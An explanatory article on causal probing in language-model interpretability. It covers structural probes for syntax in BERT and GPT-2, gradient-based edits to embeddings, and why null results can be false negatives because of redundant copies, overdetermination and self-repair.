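# Causal probing and false negatives: when probes miss syntax that language models use

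## What a probe shows, and what it takes to show that a model uses syntax

Causal probing tests whether a neural language model uses some property of a text, such as the grammatical structure of a sentence, to produce its output. Researchers train a small second model, the probe, to predict the property from the language model's internal vectors. They then edit those vectors until the probe predicts something else, run the rest of the language model on the edited vectors, and compare the new output with the original. If the output changes, the model presumably relied on something the edit changed. If the output stays the same, either the model does not use the property or the edit changed an unused copy of the information. These two cases are hard to tell apart, and researchers have already had to revise a published conclusion because of this.

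### Embeddings and parse trees

Much of this work concerns BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and trained to fill in masked words. BERT turns each word of its input into a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the smaller standard version and 1,024 in the larger. Each layer of the model then computes a new vector for every word from the vectors of the layer below. A word's embedding at a given layer is its vector there. It depends on the surrounding words, so "saw" has one embedding in "she saw him" and another in "a rusty saw".

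Linguists describe the same sentence quite differently, as a parse tree, which links each word to the word it depends on and puts the main verb at the root. Some sentences have more than one. "The girl saw the boy with the telescope" has two, depending on who has the telescope:

```
The girl has it              The boy has it

saw                          saw
├── girl                     ├── girl
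│   └── the                  │   └── the
├── boy                      └── boy
│   └── the                      ├── the
└── with                         └── with
    └── telescope                    └── telescope
        └── the                          └── the
```

A word's depth is the number of links between it and the root. The tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. When the girl has the telescope, the path from "boy" to "telescope" is boy–saw–with–telescope, so the distance is 3. When the boy has it, the path is boy–with–telescope, so the distance is 2. The two trees differ only in whether "with" is linked to "saw" or to "boy", but this changes 15 of the sentence's 28 pairwise distances by one each.

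The tree distance between two words can be very different from their distance in the sentence. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, an essay that accompanied the first probes of this kind, gives the example "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". The word "store" is right before "was" but four links away from it in the tree, while "chef", the subject of "was", is one link away.

### The structural probe

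BERT's training text contains no parse trees. *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) tests whether something like them forms in the embeddings anyway. Embeddings hold more than syntax, so the plain distance between two embeddings will not match the distance between their words in the parse tree. The paper's distance probe therefore consists of one matrix, B, which picks out a part of the embedding space. For words i and j with embeddings hᵢ and hⱼ, the predicted tree distance is ||B(hᵢ − hⱼ)||², the sum of the squared entries of B(hᵢ − hⱼ).

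Suppose each word's embedding has three numbers, "boy" minus "telescope" is (1, 1, 5), and B keeps the first two numbers and discards the third. The predicted distance is 1² + 1² = 2, which is right if the boy has the telescope and off by one if the girl has it. The third number can encode anything else about the two words without affecting the predicted tree.

Training leaves the language model alone and adjusts only B, using sentences from the Penn Treebank, a hand-parsed collection of newspaper text. With d(i,j) for the true tree distance and |s| for the number of words in sentence s, the quantity to minimise is

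```
Σ over sentences s   (1/|s|²) · Σ over word pairs i,j   | d(i,j) − ||B(hᵢ − hⱼ)||² |
```

Dividing by |s|² keeps long sentences, which have many more pairs, from dominating. The depth probe works the same way on single words. It has its own matrix B and predicts a word's depth as ||Bhᵢ||². Squaring is a practical choice. Hewitt and Manning found that squared distance fitted better than plain distance, and it encodes the same trees.

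To score a distance probe, researchers connect all the words of each test sentence using the links with the smallest total predicted distance (a minimum spanning tree). The percentage of true links that appear in this tree is the undirected unlabeled attachment score, or UUAS. The best layer of BERT-large scored 82.5. Linking each word to the next scored 48.9, and a network with random weights on top of context-free word vectors scored 59.8. The depth probe correctly identified the root of the sentence about 90% of the time. Accuracy stopped rising beyond 64 or 128 output dimensions, so B could be small.

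These are good scores, but a high UUAS doesn't show that a probe has found the right reading of an ambiguous sentence. The two trees for the telescope sentence share six of their seven links, so a probe that returned the wrong reading would still score 86 on it, above BERT-large's average. The score may also partly reflect word meaning rather than syntax. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* tested probes on grammatical nonsense in the style of "Jabberwocky", where word meanings offer no hints, and one probe lost 15.4 points of UUAS on average. The probes still beat the baselines in most cases, so part of the signal doesn't depend on word meaning.

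Both of Hewitt and Manning's probes are linear, meaning that they only multiply by a matrix before the final squaring. A non-linear probe adds one or more hidden layers, usually with a step that sets negative numbers to zero, and can find properties that a linear probe cannot. *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021) introduced a non-linear version of the distance probe.

### Decodable is not the same as used

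A property is decodable if a probe can predict it from embeddings. Hewitt and Manning showed that parse trees are, to a fair approximation, decodable from BERT, but this does not show that BERT uses them. An embedding that preserves most of the information in a sentence will also preserve most of its syntax, and later layers may never use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes such unused information as "leftover" from earlier processing.

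*Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) calls an encoding functional if the model relies on it for its predictions, and spurious if a probe can read it but the model does not rely on it. A model cannot use information that its embeddings lack, so decodability is necessary for use, but it is not sufficient.

Behavioural tests can suggest that a model tracks syntax, but they do not show which part of which embedding it uses. For example, given "The boy that holds the keys [blank] to the movies", BERT should prefer "goes" to "go", which requires knowing that the subject is "boy" and not the nearer "keys". Probe results are also a poor guide to behaviour. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) compared 32 models and found that probe scores did not predict performance on grammatical tests.

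### The dispute over how strong a probe should be

A second reason for suspicion is that the probe is also a trained model, and a powerful one might work out the parse from whatever word information the embeddings contain. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this. For part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on from a set of 45 tags, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. The random tags have nothing to do with English, so a probe can get them right only by memorising them. The difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on this control task indicates how far its success reflects the embeddings. Hewitt and Liang called this difference "selectivity", but researchers who score edits to embeddings now use that word for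 another quantity, so "control gap" is the safer term.

On embeddings from ELMo, a slightly older model than BERT, a linear probe tagged 97.2% of words correctly on the real task and 71.2% on the control task. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The hidden layer added only a tenth of a point on the real task but more than 21 points on the control task, which measures memorisation. The results were worse for a syntactic task, finding the word that each word depends on. There, the one-hidden-layer probe did slightly better on the control task (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%), and a simpler bilinear probe had a control gap of only 6.6 points.

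Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, took the opposite side. If probing is supposed to measure how much information embeddings R carry about a property T, they argued, then the quantity of interest is the mutual information:

I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R)

Here H(T) is the uncertainty about the property, and H(T|R) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who has the embedding. Nobody can compute H(T|R) directly, but a probe's cross-entropy, a measure of its average prediction error, is never lower than H(T|R). Every probe therefore gives a lower bound on the information, and a probe with lower cross-entropy gives a tighter bound. On this account, researchers should always use the strongest probe available, and they needn't worry that the probe "just learned the task", because learning the task from R is the same as finding the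 information in R. Pimentel and colleagues also objected to control tasks because the ideal solution to one is a lookup table. Preferring large control gaps therefore means preferring probes that memorise badly, even though memorising words is part of knowing a language.

As Pimentel and colleagues acknowledged, their argument implies that a perfect probe would measure a fact about English and reveal nothing about BERT. As long as no two sentences receive identical embeddings, one could in principle reconstruct a sentence from its embeddings, so the embeddings hold exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does. Models can still differ in how easily a probe can extract this information. They urged the field to measure that ease of extraction but offered no measure. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed one that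 penalizes a probe for its complexity as well as its errors.

Control tasks remained in use after the argument ended. Barez and colleagues still recommend them, together with the simplest adequate probe, and *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports control gaps for probes on two much newer models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. But neither camp's position directly addresses whether a model uses the information. The information-theoretic argument shows that the information is almost certainly present, and control tasks show how much of a probe's score could have come from memorising. If an outside probe can easily extract a property, that is only a reason to suspect that the later layers extract it too.

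### Four possible outcomes

Causal probing replaces arguments about the probe with an experiment that changes the model's internal state and checks whether its behaviour changes. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, describes an early case involving an older type of network that sometimes chose the wrong verb form. Giulianelli and colleagues adjusted the network's internal state so that a probe's reading of singular or plural moved towards the correct answer, and the network's choices improved. Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, applied the approach to whole parse trees. For example, a question-answering model is given the telescope sentence and asked who had the telescope. The method then edits the embeddings in small steps that reduce the probe's error relative to the other parse tree, until the probe outputs that tree. If the model uses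 the syntax that the probe reads, its answer should move from the girl towards the boy, or the other way round.

Tucker and colleagues presented this partly as a way past the dispute over probe strength. If the output changes in the direction that the new tree predicts, the probe has found something the model uses, however many layers the probe has. They could therefore test probes with two and three layers alongside linear ones. The argument is weaker for a null result, where an edit changes the probe's reading but not the model's output. A null result might also mean that a strong probe was doing its own parsing, which is the original worry about probe strength.

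Setting what the model really does against what the experiment finds gives four cases:

| | Output changes after the edit | Output stays the same (null result) |
|---|---|---|
| **Model uses syntax** | True positive | **False negative**: the edit missed the syntax that the model reads |
| **Model does not use syntax** | False positive: the edit disturbed something else | True negative |

The experimenter sees only which column the result falls in. False positives are a real problem, but the experimenter can check for them by testing whether the output moved in the direction that the new tree predicts or merely got worse. A false negative looks exactly like a true negative. Barez and colleagues warn that unchanged performance after an edit that deletes a property does not establish that the model ignores that information, because the model may hold a second copy or reach the same answer in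 another way.

The warning matters because people soon restate a null result such as "this edit did not change the output" as "this model does not use syntax". Tucker, Qian and Levy reported that ordinary BERT appeared to use syntax when predicting masked words, but that a BERT fine-tuned for question answering did not. A year later, the same three researchers and two colleagues used a different kind of probe and found evidence that a question-answering BERT does use syntax (Tucker, Eisape and colleagues, 2022, *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*).

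The more often a test misses syntax that models use, the weaker the evidence from a null result. Suppose, for illustration, that before the test we think there is a 50% chance that a model uses syntax, and that models that don't use syntax always give a null result. If the test misses 10% of the models that use syntax, a null result lowers the chance that this model uses it from 50% to about 9%. If the test misses 50% of them, the chance falls only to 33%. If it misses 90%, the chance barely changes, falling to 47%.

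## Running the basic test: editing embeddings through a probe

Experiments of this kind usually start from a procedure that Tucker and colleagues published in 2021. It has four steps, from writing the test sentences to comparing the model's outputs. Later researchers have changed the probe and the editing method but mostly kept these steps.

### An earlier version for singular and plural

In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) ran their experiment on verb forms with an LSTM, a network that reads a sentence one word at a time and updates its memory with each word. Nouns between the subject and the verb could mislead the network. In sentences it got wrong, the probes' readings of singular or plural were already less accurate at the subject, before any distracting noun appeared.

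The researchers paused the network just after the subject, calculated a small change to its state that would reduce the probe's error, applied it, and ran the network on the rest of the sentence. In "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests", the unedited network gave "suggest" a slightly higher probability than "suggests". After the edit, "suggests" was clearly more probable, and the predictions for the words in between barely changed. Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on natural sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsense sentences with the same grammar. There were only 41 natural sentences, so the gain there was three sentences. The gain of 18 among the 369 nonsense sentences is more convincing.

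This edit always pushed towards the correct answer. Tucker and colleagues chose sentences where either of two parse trees is correct.

### Step 1: write sentences with two valid parses

The test needs ambiguous sentences whose parses lead to different words in the output. Tucker and colleagues tested two models, with two suites of sentences for each. One was BERT-large, which predicts masked words. The other was a BERT model fine-tuned on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, to answer questions by selecting a span of the text it is given.

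| Suite | Template | Example | What each parse calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination (masked word, 243 sentences) | The NOUN1 VERB the NOUN2 and the NOUN3 [blank] ADJECTIVE. | The woman saw the boy and the dog [blank] falling. | Boy and dog joined: "were". Two clauses joined: "was". |
| NP/Z (masked word, 60 sentences) | When the NOUN1 VERB1 the NOUN2 [blank] VERB2. | When the dog scratched the vet [blank] ran. | "The vet" is the subject of "ran": an adverb. "The vet" is the object of "scratched": a noun or pronoun. |
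| Relative clause (question answering, 192 sentences) | The ADJ1 NOUN1 and ADJ2 NOUN2 who were ADJ3 VERB the NOUN3. Who was ADJ3? | The smart women and rich men who were desperate bribed the judge. Who was desperate? | Clause describes both groups: "The smart women and rich men". Clause describes the men: "rich men". |
| NP/VP (question answering, 144 sentences) | The NOUN1 VERB the NOUN2 with the NOUN3. Who had the NOUN3? | The girl saw the boy with the telescope. Who had the telescope? | "With" belongs to the verb: the girl. "With" belongs to the noun: the boy. |

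In the plural reading of the Coordination example, the woman saw that the boy and the dog were falling. In the singular reading, she saw the boy and, separately, the dog was falling.

NP/Z stands for "noun phrase or zero", because the first verb can take the following noun phrase as its object or take no object at all. If the dog scratched the vet, "ran" still needs a subject, such as "she", in the blank. If the dog was just scratching, the vet ran, and only a word like "immediately" fits. Psycholinguists have studied such sentences for decades because readers tend to adopt the object reading first and then have to revise it. Of the 60 sentences, 24 came from a 2004 psycholinguistics experiment. The other 36 were new, added for statistical power, and gave similar results.

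Templates make it easy to produce hundreds of sentences with both parse trees attached, but the sentences are nearly identical. The 243 Coordination sentences differ only in which of three words fills each of five slots, so a significant effect across them is good evidence about this construction but weak evidence about English in general. The NP/VP word lists also generate "The man buried the dog with the shovel", which is grammatically ambiguous but has only one sensible reading. A model might well give the answer that fits that reading regardless of how an edit changes the syntax encoded in its embeddings.

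### Step 2: train a probe for each layer

Each layer needs its own probe because different layers can encode the same property in different directions. Researchers also don't know beforehand at which layers an edit would matter. The model may not have computed the parse yet at an early layer, and may already have finished using it by a late one.

Tucker and colleagues used four kinds of probe: the linear depth and distance probes of Hewitt and Manning, and non-linear distance probes with two and three layers. The non-linear probes had hidden layers of 1,024 units. With 25 sets of embeddings per model (the input vectors and the output of 24 layers), this makes 200 probes. They also tried non-linear depth probes, which behaved much like the linear depth probe.

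The probes trained on 5,000 entries from the Penn Treebank, so they learned to parse from newspaper text rather than from the templates. They scored well on both the masked-word model and the question-answering model, and the non-linear distance probes scored better than the linear one. By the standards of ordinary probing, syntax was decodable from both models.

### Step 3: edit the embeddings

Suppose the experimenter wants to edit layer k. The first k layers turn the sentence into embeddings z, one vector per word. The probe f reads a parse from z, and a loss L measures how far that parse is from a target parse p. The edit starts from the real embeddings and repeatedly moves them in the direction that reduces the loss:

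```
start:    z′ = z
repeat:   z′ ← z′ − η · ∇L(f(z′), p)      gradient taken with respect to z′
```

Here η is the step size. The computation is the same one that trains a neural network, except that it changes the input to the probe and keeps the weights of the probe and the language model fixed.

The earlier toy distance probe, which keeps only the first two numbers of each embedding, shows what one step does. With "boy" minus "telescope" at (1, 1, 5), it predicts a distance of 2, meaning that the boy has the telescope. To change the parse so that the girl has it, the distance has to become 3. The loss for this pair is |3 − 2| = 1, and its gradient with respect to "boy" is (−2, −2, 0). With a step size of 0.05, "boy" moves by (0.1, 0.1, 0) and "telescope" by the same amount in the opposite direction. Their difference becomes (1.2, 1.2, 5), and the predicted distance rises to 2.88. The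 third number will stay at 5 however many steps follow, because B discards it and the gradient there is always zero.

The real loss covers all pairs of words, including the 13 pairs in the telescope sentence whose distance should stay the same. It therefore penalizes edits that fix one link by breaking another.

Tucker and colleagues updated the embeddings with Adam, a standard optimiser that adapts the step size for each number separately, using a learning rate of 0.0001. They stopped after 5,000 updates in a row without improvement in the probe's loss. This "patience" setting did not seem to matter much, since values down to 50 gave similar results. One edit took under a minute on a desktop graphics card, and edits run in batches of 80 averaged less than a second each.

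This procedure doesn't limit how far the embeddings can move, though later versions often do. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) tested gradient edits that keep each number in an embedding within a fixed distance of its original value. It scored the edits for completeness (how fully they changed the targeted property) and selectivity (how little they disturbed other properties).

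The same edit also works outside language. Othello-GPT is a model trained on moves in the board game Othello. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes using a probe to change the model's internal record of a single square. The model's predictions of which moves were legal then changed.

### Step 4: run the remaining layers and compare

The edited embeddings go back into the model at layer k, and the remaining layers run as usual. This gives three outputs to compare for each sentence and layer: one from the original embeddings and one from the edit towards each of the two parses.

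For the masked-word model, Tucker and colleagues looked only at a short list of candidate words. In the Coordination suite these were "was", "is", "were", "are" and "as". ("As" fits the plural reading, since the woman could have seen the boy and the dog as falling.) In the NP/Z suite they used 18 words that the model had ranked highly either before or after editing. They rescaled the probabilities so that the candidates summed to one, then added up the share for each reading. This isolates the model's preference between the two readings, but it would not reveal an edit that made the model predict a word outside the list.

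For the question-answering model, they measured where the answer started, because the possible answers "The smart women and rich men" and "rich men" end on the same word but start on different ones.

At each layer, they then tested whether the edit towards the plural parse raised the probability of plural words above its original value, and whether it raised that probability more than the edit towards the singular parse did. I would put more weight on the second comparison, because any edit disturbs the embeddings, and that alone can shift probabilities. Both edits cause such a disturbance, so the difference between their effects should mostly reflect the parse. They used a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares paired measurements on the same sentence, with a threshold of p < 0.01.

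### Why ambiguous sentences help

This procedure resembles an adversarial attack. In the classic version, an attacker follows a classifier's gradient to make tiny changes to an image until the classifier mislabels it, while a person sees no difference. Neural networks are easy to fool in this way, so changing an output with a gradient-based edit shows little about how a network normally works.

Tucker and colleagues answered that an attack is meant to produce a wrong label, while both of their edits move the embeddings toward a legitimate reading of the sentence. For either reading, the experimenter can say in advance how a model that uses syntax should respond. If the sentence were unambiguous, the target parse would have to be wrong, and it would be unclear how the model should respond to embeddings that contradict the words.

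The search also uses only the gradient of the probe's loss, which does not depend on the language model's prediction, whereas an attacker directly optimises the output they want to change. If the prediction still moves towards "were" under one parse and "was" under the other, it is hard to attribute the shift to the search exploiting a quirk of the model's output.

The search can still exploit quirks of the probe. *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023) reports edits made through non-linear probes for the intermediate variables in a computation. The edits changed both the probe's reading and the model's output, but the output almost never changed to the answer that the new value implied. Edits to a variable that should have made no difference did just as much damage. The paper concludes that the edited embeddings acted more like adversarial examples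 to the probe. Using ambiguous sentences with predictable outputs guards against mistaking such damage for a positive result, but the damage can still produce a misleading null result.

### The masked-word model followed the parse

With the three-layer distance probe, the masked-word model's predictions moved the right way in both suites and over a wide range of layers:

| Suite and words counted | Probability rose above the original | Edit towards the matching parse had the larger effect |
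|---|---|---|
| Coordination, plural words | Layers 6 to 14, among others | Layers 4 to 21 |
| NP/Z, adverbs | Layers 4 to 13 | Layers 5 to 19 |

For one NP/Z sentence, the unedited model predicted "it" or "they". Editing the layer 5 embeddings towards one parse made adverbs such as "suddenly" more likely predictions, and editing them towards the other did the same for nouns. Tucker and colleagues also drew the trees that the probe decoded from the edited embeddings, and these matched the intended trees.

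Edits made through the linear distance probe steered BERT less well than edits made through the non-linear probes. The three-layer probe should not have had this advantage if it had merely been doing its own parsing. Tucker and colleagues suggested that the usual advice to prefer simple probes may be misleading.

Editing embeddings through depth probes produced no consistent change in either suite, although the probes predicted word depths accurately. The paper takes this as a sign that BERT relies on something like tree distances rather than depths. That is possible, but it rests on a null result, and the depth probe may have found a version of the depth information that BERT does not use.

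In 2022, Tucker and colleagues repeated the experiment on the smaller BERT-base, using the same Coordination sentences. Edits made through standard distance probes again shifted the masked-word predictions as expected, and edits made through standard depth probes again had little or no effect.

### The question-answering model did not

None of the four probes had a consistent effect on the question-answering model. Even with the three-layer distance probe, the choice of layer affected the answer more than the choice of parse did. If the model were using the edited syntax, its answers should have differed between the two parses.

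The trees that the probe read from the edited embeddings had the intended structure, so a weak edit is not an obvious explanation. Tucker and colleagues therefore suggested that the model "may not have learned to use" the syntax that the probes detected, though they acknowledged that they could not prove it. Their reasons were that the same procedure had worked on the masked-word model and that an earlier study had found that fine-tuning on specific tasks makes a model's representations of language less like those of people.

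The first reason is weaker than it looks. Success on the masked-word model shows that the method can detect the use of syntax, but not that it would do so in a different model. The two models were also tested on different constructions, Coordination and NP/Z sentences for the masked-word model and relative clauses and telescope sentences for the question-answering model, so the difference in results could come from either the models or the constructions. Agarwal and colleagues fairly describe the 2021 effects as not robust across models or probes. The 2021 group's later dropout probes did find an effect in a question-answering BERT.

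### Extending the test to left-to-right models

BERT processes the whole sentence at once, while GPT-style models predict each word from the words before it. In a GPT-style model, the embedding of an early word therefore cannot change when a later word resolves the sentence's structure. An experimenter who wants to change the model's next-word prediction has to edit a parse tree that covers only the words so far.

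Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues (2022) ran this test on GPT-2 and the larger GPT-2 XL in *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models*. Their probes predict the moves of a simple parser that keeps a stack of partial trees. At each point the parser either links the top two trees, in one direction or the other, or reads the next word. The edit changes the embeddings to make the probe favour the moves for one reading of the sentence. For example, after "Even though the band left the party", the continuation "went on" makes sense only if "the party" is its subject. An edit towards that reading should make "went on" more likely.

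They compared three probe designs. The first, a geometric probe, calculated the parser's moves from tree distances and depths, much as a structural probe would. The second fed the embeddings of the top two words on the stack into a small neural network, with no assumptions about distance. The third used all the earlier words instead of the stack. Only edits through the small neural network shifted the continuations in the expected directions, and they did so at several layers of both models.

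The largest effect was at layer 2 of the smaller GPT-2, where the continuations that fit the edited reading became about eight times as likely. (The paper also gives this as 3 nats, but that would be a factor of about 20. Eightfold is 3 bits.) Eisape and colleagues describe the effects as small in absolute terms, and they were harder to interpret on control continuations that fitted both readings or neither. Even so, using only the geometric probe would have produced a null result, although the model's predictions do respond to edits of its syntax.

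Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, object that even the successful probe assumes a parsing mechanism that the language model is unlikely to have. They instead used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. In the small model Pythia-70m, some of these features responded to subjects, objects or the ends of clauses. Hanna and Mueller reversed the model's preferred reading of NP/Z sentences by switching the subject features on and the object features off at the last noun, and also changing the end-of-clause features. Changing the same number of random features did nothing. So the evidence that left-to-right models use syntax to predict the next word does not depend on a probe built like a parser.

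Gemma 2, a newer model with about 2 billion parameters, also answered questions about what such sentences mean. For example, a reader who has recovered from the false start in "The boy fed the chicken smiled" knows that the boy did not feed the chicken. The model answered 70.9% of these questions correctly for NP/Z sentences. But the features behind its answers overlapped only 0.2% with those behind its next-word predictions, and editing the syntactic features hardly changed its accuracy. Many of the features that mattered most simply made the answer "Yes" more likely.

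This resembles the split that Tucker and colleagues proposed for their two BERTs, in which syntax guides word prediction but not question answering, so their explanation was at least reasonable. But it is hardly independent confirmation, because it comes from a different model and again depends partly on an edit that had little effect. Hanna and Mueller say they cannot rule out syntactic mechanisms that their method did not find.

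## Why the test can miss syntax that the model uses

In the 2021 question-answering experiment, the probes read the intended trees from the edited embeddings, but the model's answers did not change to match. A year later, Tucker and colleagues showed that this could happen even in a model that relies on syntax, because the embedding may hold the same information more than once.

### One copy for the probe, another for the model

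Suppose a list of numbers d describes a word's place in the parse tree, and the first k layers of a model write d into the embedding twice. The later layers read copy 1 and ignore copy 2. A probe trained on the whole embedding can predict the tree from either copy, so it may learn to read copy 2 and multiply copy 1 by zero. It will score perfectly, and nothing in its training penalises this solution.

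The edit follows the gradient of the probe's loss, which is always zero for numbers that the probe ignores, so copy 1 stays as it was. For the telescope sentence, an edit towards the reading in which the boy has the telescope gives:

| | Copy 1 (the later layers read it) | Copy 2 (the probe reads it) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | The girl has it | The girl has it |
| After the edit | The girl has it | The boy has it |

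The probe now outputs the new tree, but the model still answers "the girl". The experimenter records a null result, which is a false negative.

In a plot with copy 1 on the horizontal axis and copy 2 on the vertical, sentences with one parse lie at the top right and sentences with the other at the bottom left. The model uses horizontal position to tell them apart, while the probe uses vertical position, and both sort every real sentence correctly. They disagree only in the other two corners, where no real sentence falls, and the edit moves the embedding into one of those corners. So a probe's accuracy on ordinary text, however high, can't show whether it uses the same copy as the model.

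### A numerical example

Real copies are unlikely to be identical, and unequal copies make the problem worse. The numbers below are made up for illustration.

Let s be +1 for one parse and −1 for the other, and let the embedding consist of two numbers with independent noise:

```
copy 1 = s + noise with variance 1
copy 2 = s + noise with variance 0.01
```

The best linear probe weights each copy by the inverse of its noise variance, which gives weights of 1 and 100:

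```
reading = (copy 1 + 100 · copy 2) / 101
```

An embedding of (1, 1) gives a reading of 1. To flip the parse, the edit has to bring the reading to −1. The gradient points along (1, 100), so whenever the edit moves copy 1 by some amount, it moves copy 2 by a hundred times as much. The smallest edit that does the job is

```
(1, 1) − (202 / 10,001) · (1, 100) ≈ (0.98, −1.02)
```

A model that uses copy 2 would switch to the other parse, but a model that uses copy 1 would not, because the edit only lowers copy 1 from 1 to 0.98. A stronger edit wouldn't help much. Lowering copy 1 to zero would also move copy 2 to −99, far outside its normal range, and any change in the output would be hard to interpret.

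The probe's accuracy doesn't reveal this problem either, because a probe that reads only copy 2 is almost as accurate as one that reads both copies. The noise variance is 0.01 with copy 2 alone and about 0.0099 with the best combination of the two.

The model reads the noisier copy even though that copy has the right sign only 84% of the time. This may be because what looks like noise to the probe is information the model can use. BERT is trained to predict words, not trees, so a number that mixes syntax with something about meaning might be more useful to its later layers than one that records only tree depth.

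If the two copies were equally noisy, the best weights would be equal, the smallest edit would change (1, 1) to (−1, −1), and either model would react. Identical copies are also less of a problem for a linear probe than the original argument suggests. Gradient descent gives the weights on two identical inputs the same updates, so if both weights start near zero, they end up nearly equal. The risk is greatest when the probe can read one copy much more easily than the other.

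The choice of optimiser also matters. The example assumes plain gradient steps, but Tucker and colleagues used Adam, which adjusts the step size for each number separately. In the example, Adam would move both numbers at the same speed and flip both copies, but only because each copy is stored in its own number. In a real embedding, a copy is more likely to be a pattern across hundreds of numbers that also encode other information, and equal steps in the individual numbers would not necessarily move every such pattern.

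Non-linear probes have the same problem. A hidden layer lets a probe combine numbers in more complicated ways, but training still rewards only correct predictions, so the probe doesn't have to use a copy that it doesn't need. In the usual hidden layers, a unit whose output is zero for a given sentence also passes no gradient back, so the edit can miss a copy in that sentence even if the probe uses it in others. Tucker and colleagues used a three-layer probe as well as simpler ones when they got their null result on the question-answering model in 2021. The 2022 remedy was to hide random parts of the embedding while training the probe, so that it could not depend on a single copy.

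### When either copy is enough

If the model instead uses both copies of the syntactic information, and either is enough to produce the output, a probe can give a null result even when it has found a copy the model uses.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, connects this to an old problem in the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, both rocks hit it at the same moment, and it shatters. Either rock alone would have shattered it, so someone who tested for causes by removing one rock at a time would conclude that neither broke the bottle. Philosophers call this overdetermination. In a related case, called preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle used to be. The bottle would still have shattered without Suzy's rock, because Billy's would have hit it.

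In Mueller's version for neural networks, two neurons each raise the activation of a third, which levels off at a maximum. For example, the third neuron might output 0.05 with neither input, 0.95 with one and 0.9999 with both. Removing either input alone would then lower the output by only about 0.05, which is easy to dismiss, even though removing both would lower it by about 0.95.

Causal probing usually sets a property to another value instead of deleting it, which can help reveal redundant copies of that property. Suppose that BERT predicts "were" whenever at least one of two copies indicates the plural parse. If both indicate plural, changing one to singular has no effect, but if both indicate singular, changing one to plural changes the prediction. The basic test edits towards both parses, so it could detect this arrangement as long as some of the sentences start out with the singular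 reading. Mueller similarly recommends that interpretability researchers in general both remove a component where it is active and activate it where it is not. This check can still miss some redundancy, because if the model had three copies and followed the majority, editing one of them would have no effect in either direction.

This case also shows a problem with how Tucker and colleagues define use. They say a model uses a copy if the gradient of its output with respect to that copy is not zero. When either of two copies is enough, a small change to one may barely change the output. By this definition, the model would then use neither copy, even though it would fail if both were removed.

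It is unclear how often this happens. Mueller notes that, as of 2024, nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several causes produce the same output, their effects usually add up, so a researcher can measure the difference each one makes. Preemption is better documented.

### Later layers that compensate for damage

The standard example of preemption comes from GPT-2 small and the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Three of the model's attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between words, copy "Mary" to the output. The model gives every possible next word a raw score, called a logit, and the logit for "Mary" is normally 2.57 higher than for "John". In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that deleting all three heads changes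 this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads make up for the loss. Deleting the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model completing factual statements. When they replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, a later attention layer often contributed more to the model's top answer. Some late feed-forward layers that normally lower the top answer's logit also lowered it less. At the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. An earlier hypothesis was that such compensation comes from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so might teach it to keep backups. This model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole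 explanation.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended this to single heads, ordinary text and several families of models. They define self-repair as the part of a deleted head's direct effect on the output that the rest of the model restores. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct word and deleting it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found a lot of self-repair in later layers, but it was incomplete on average and varied widely from word to word, sometimes exceeding the effect that was removed.

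Some of the repair has little to do with backups. Before a model computes its logits, it divides the final embedding by a measure of its length. Deleting a head often shortens the embedding, so the division makes everything that remains larger. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect, though they describe the figure as only a rough guide. They call another mechanism anti-erasure. Suppose that one component adds x to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7x. Deleting the first also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x even though no backup has taken over.

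Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that such brakes account for self-repair in general. They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that were judging statements true or false. In each, one or two neurons carried just over half of the preference for the correct answer. The researchers scaled the signal in these main neurons by a factor λ, where 1 is the normal signal, 0 removes it and −1 replaces it with the signal for the opposite answer. Between −1 and 1, the contribution of a later unit followed roughly a straight line:

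contribution = baseline + γλ

A unit with a negative γ opposes the main signal in the intact model and opposes it less as the signal weakens. Of 81 candidate units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three values of λ also predicted the contributions at values in between. In GPT-2 small's name task, seven of the ten heads that the researchers could test followed the same rule, all with negative slopes.

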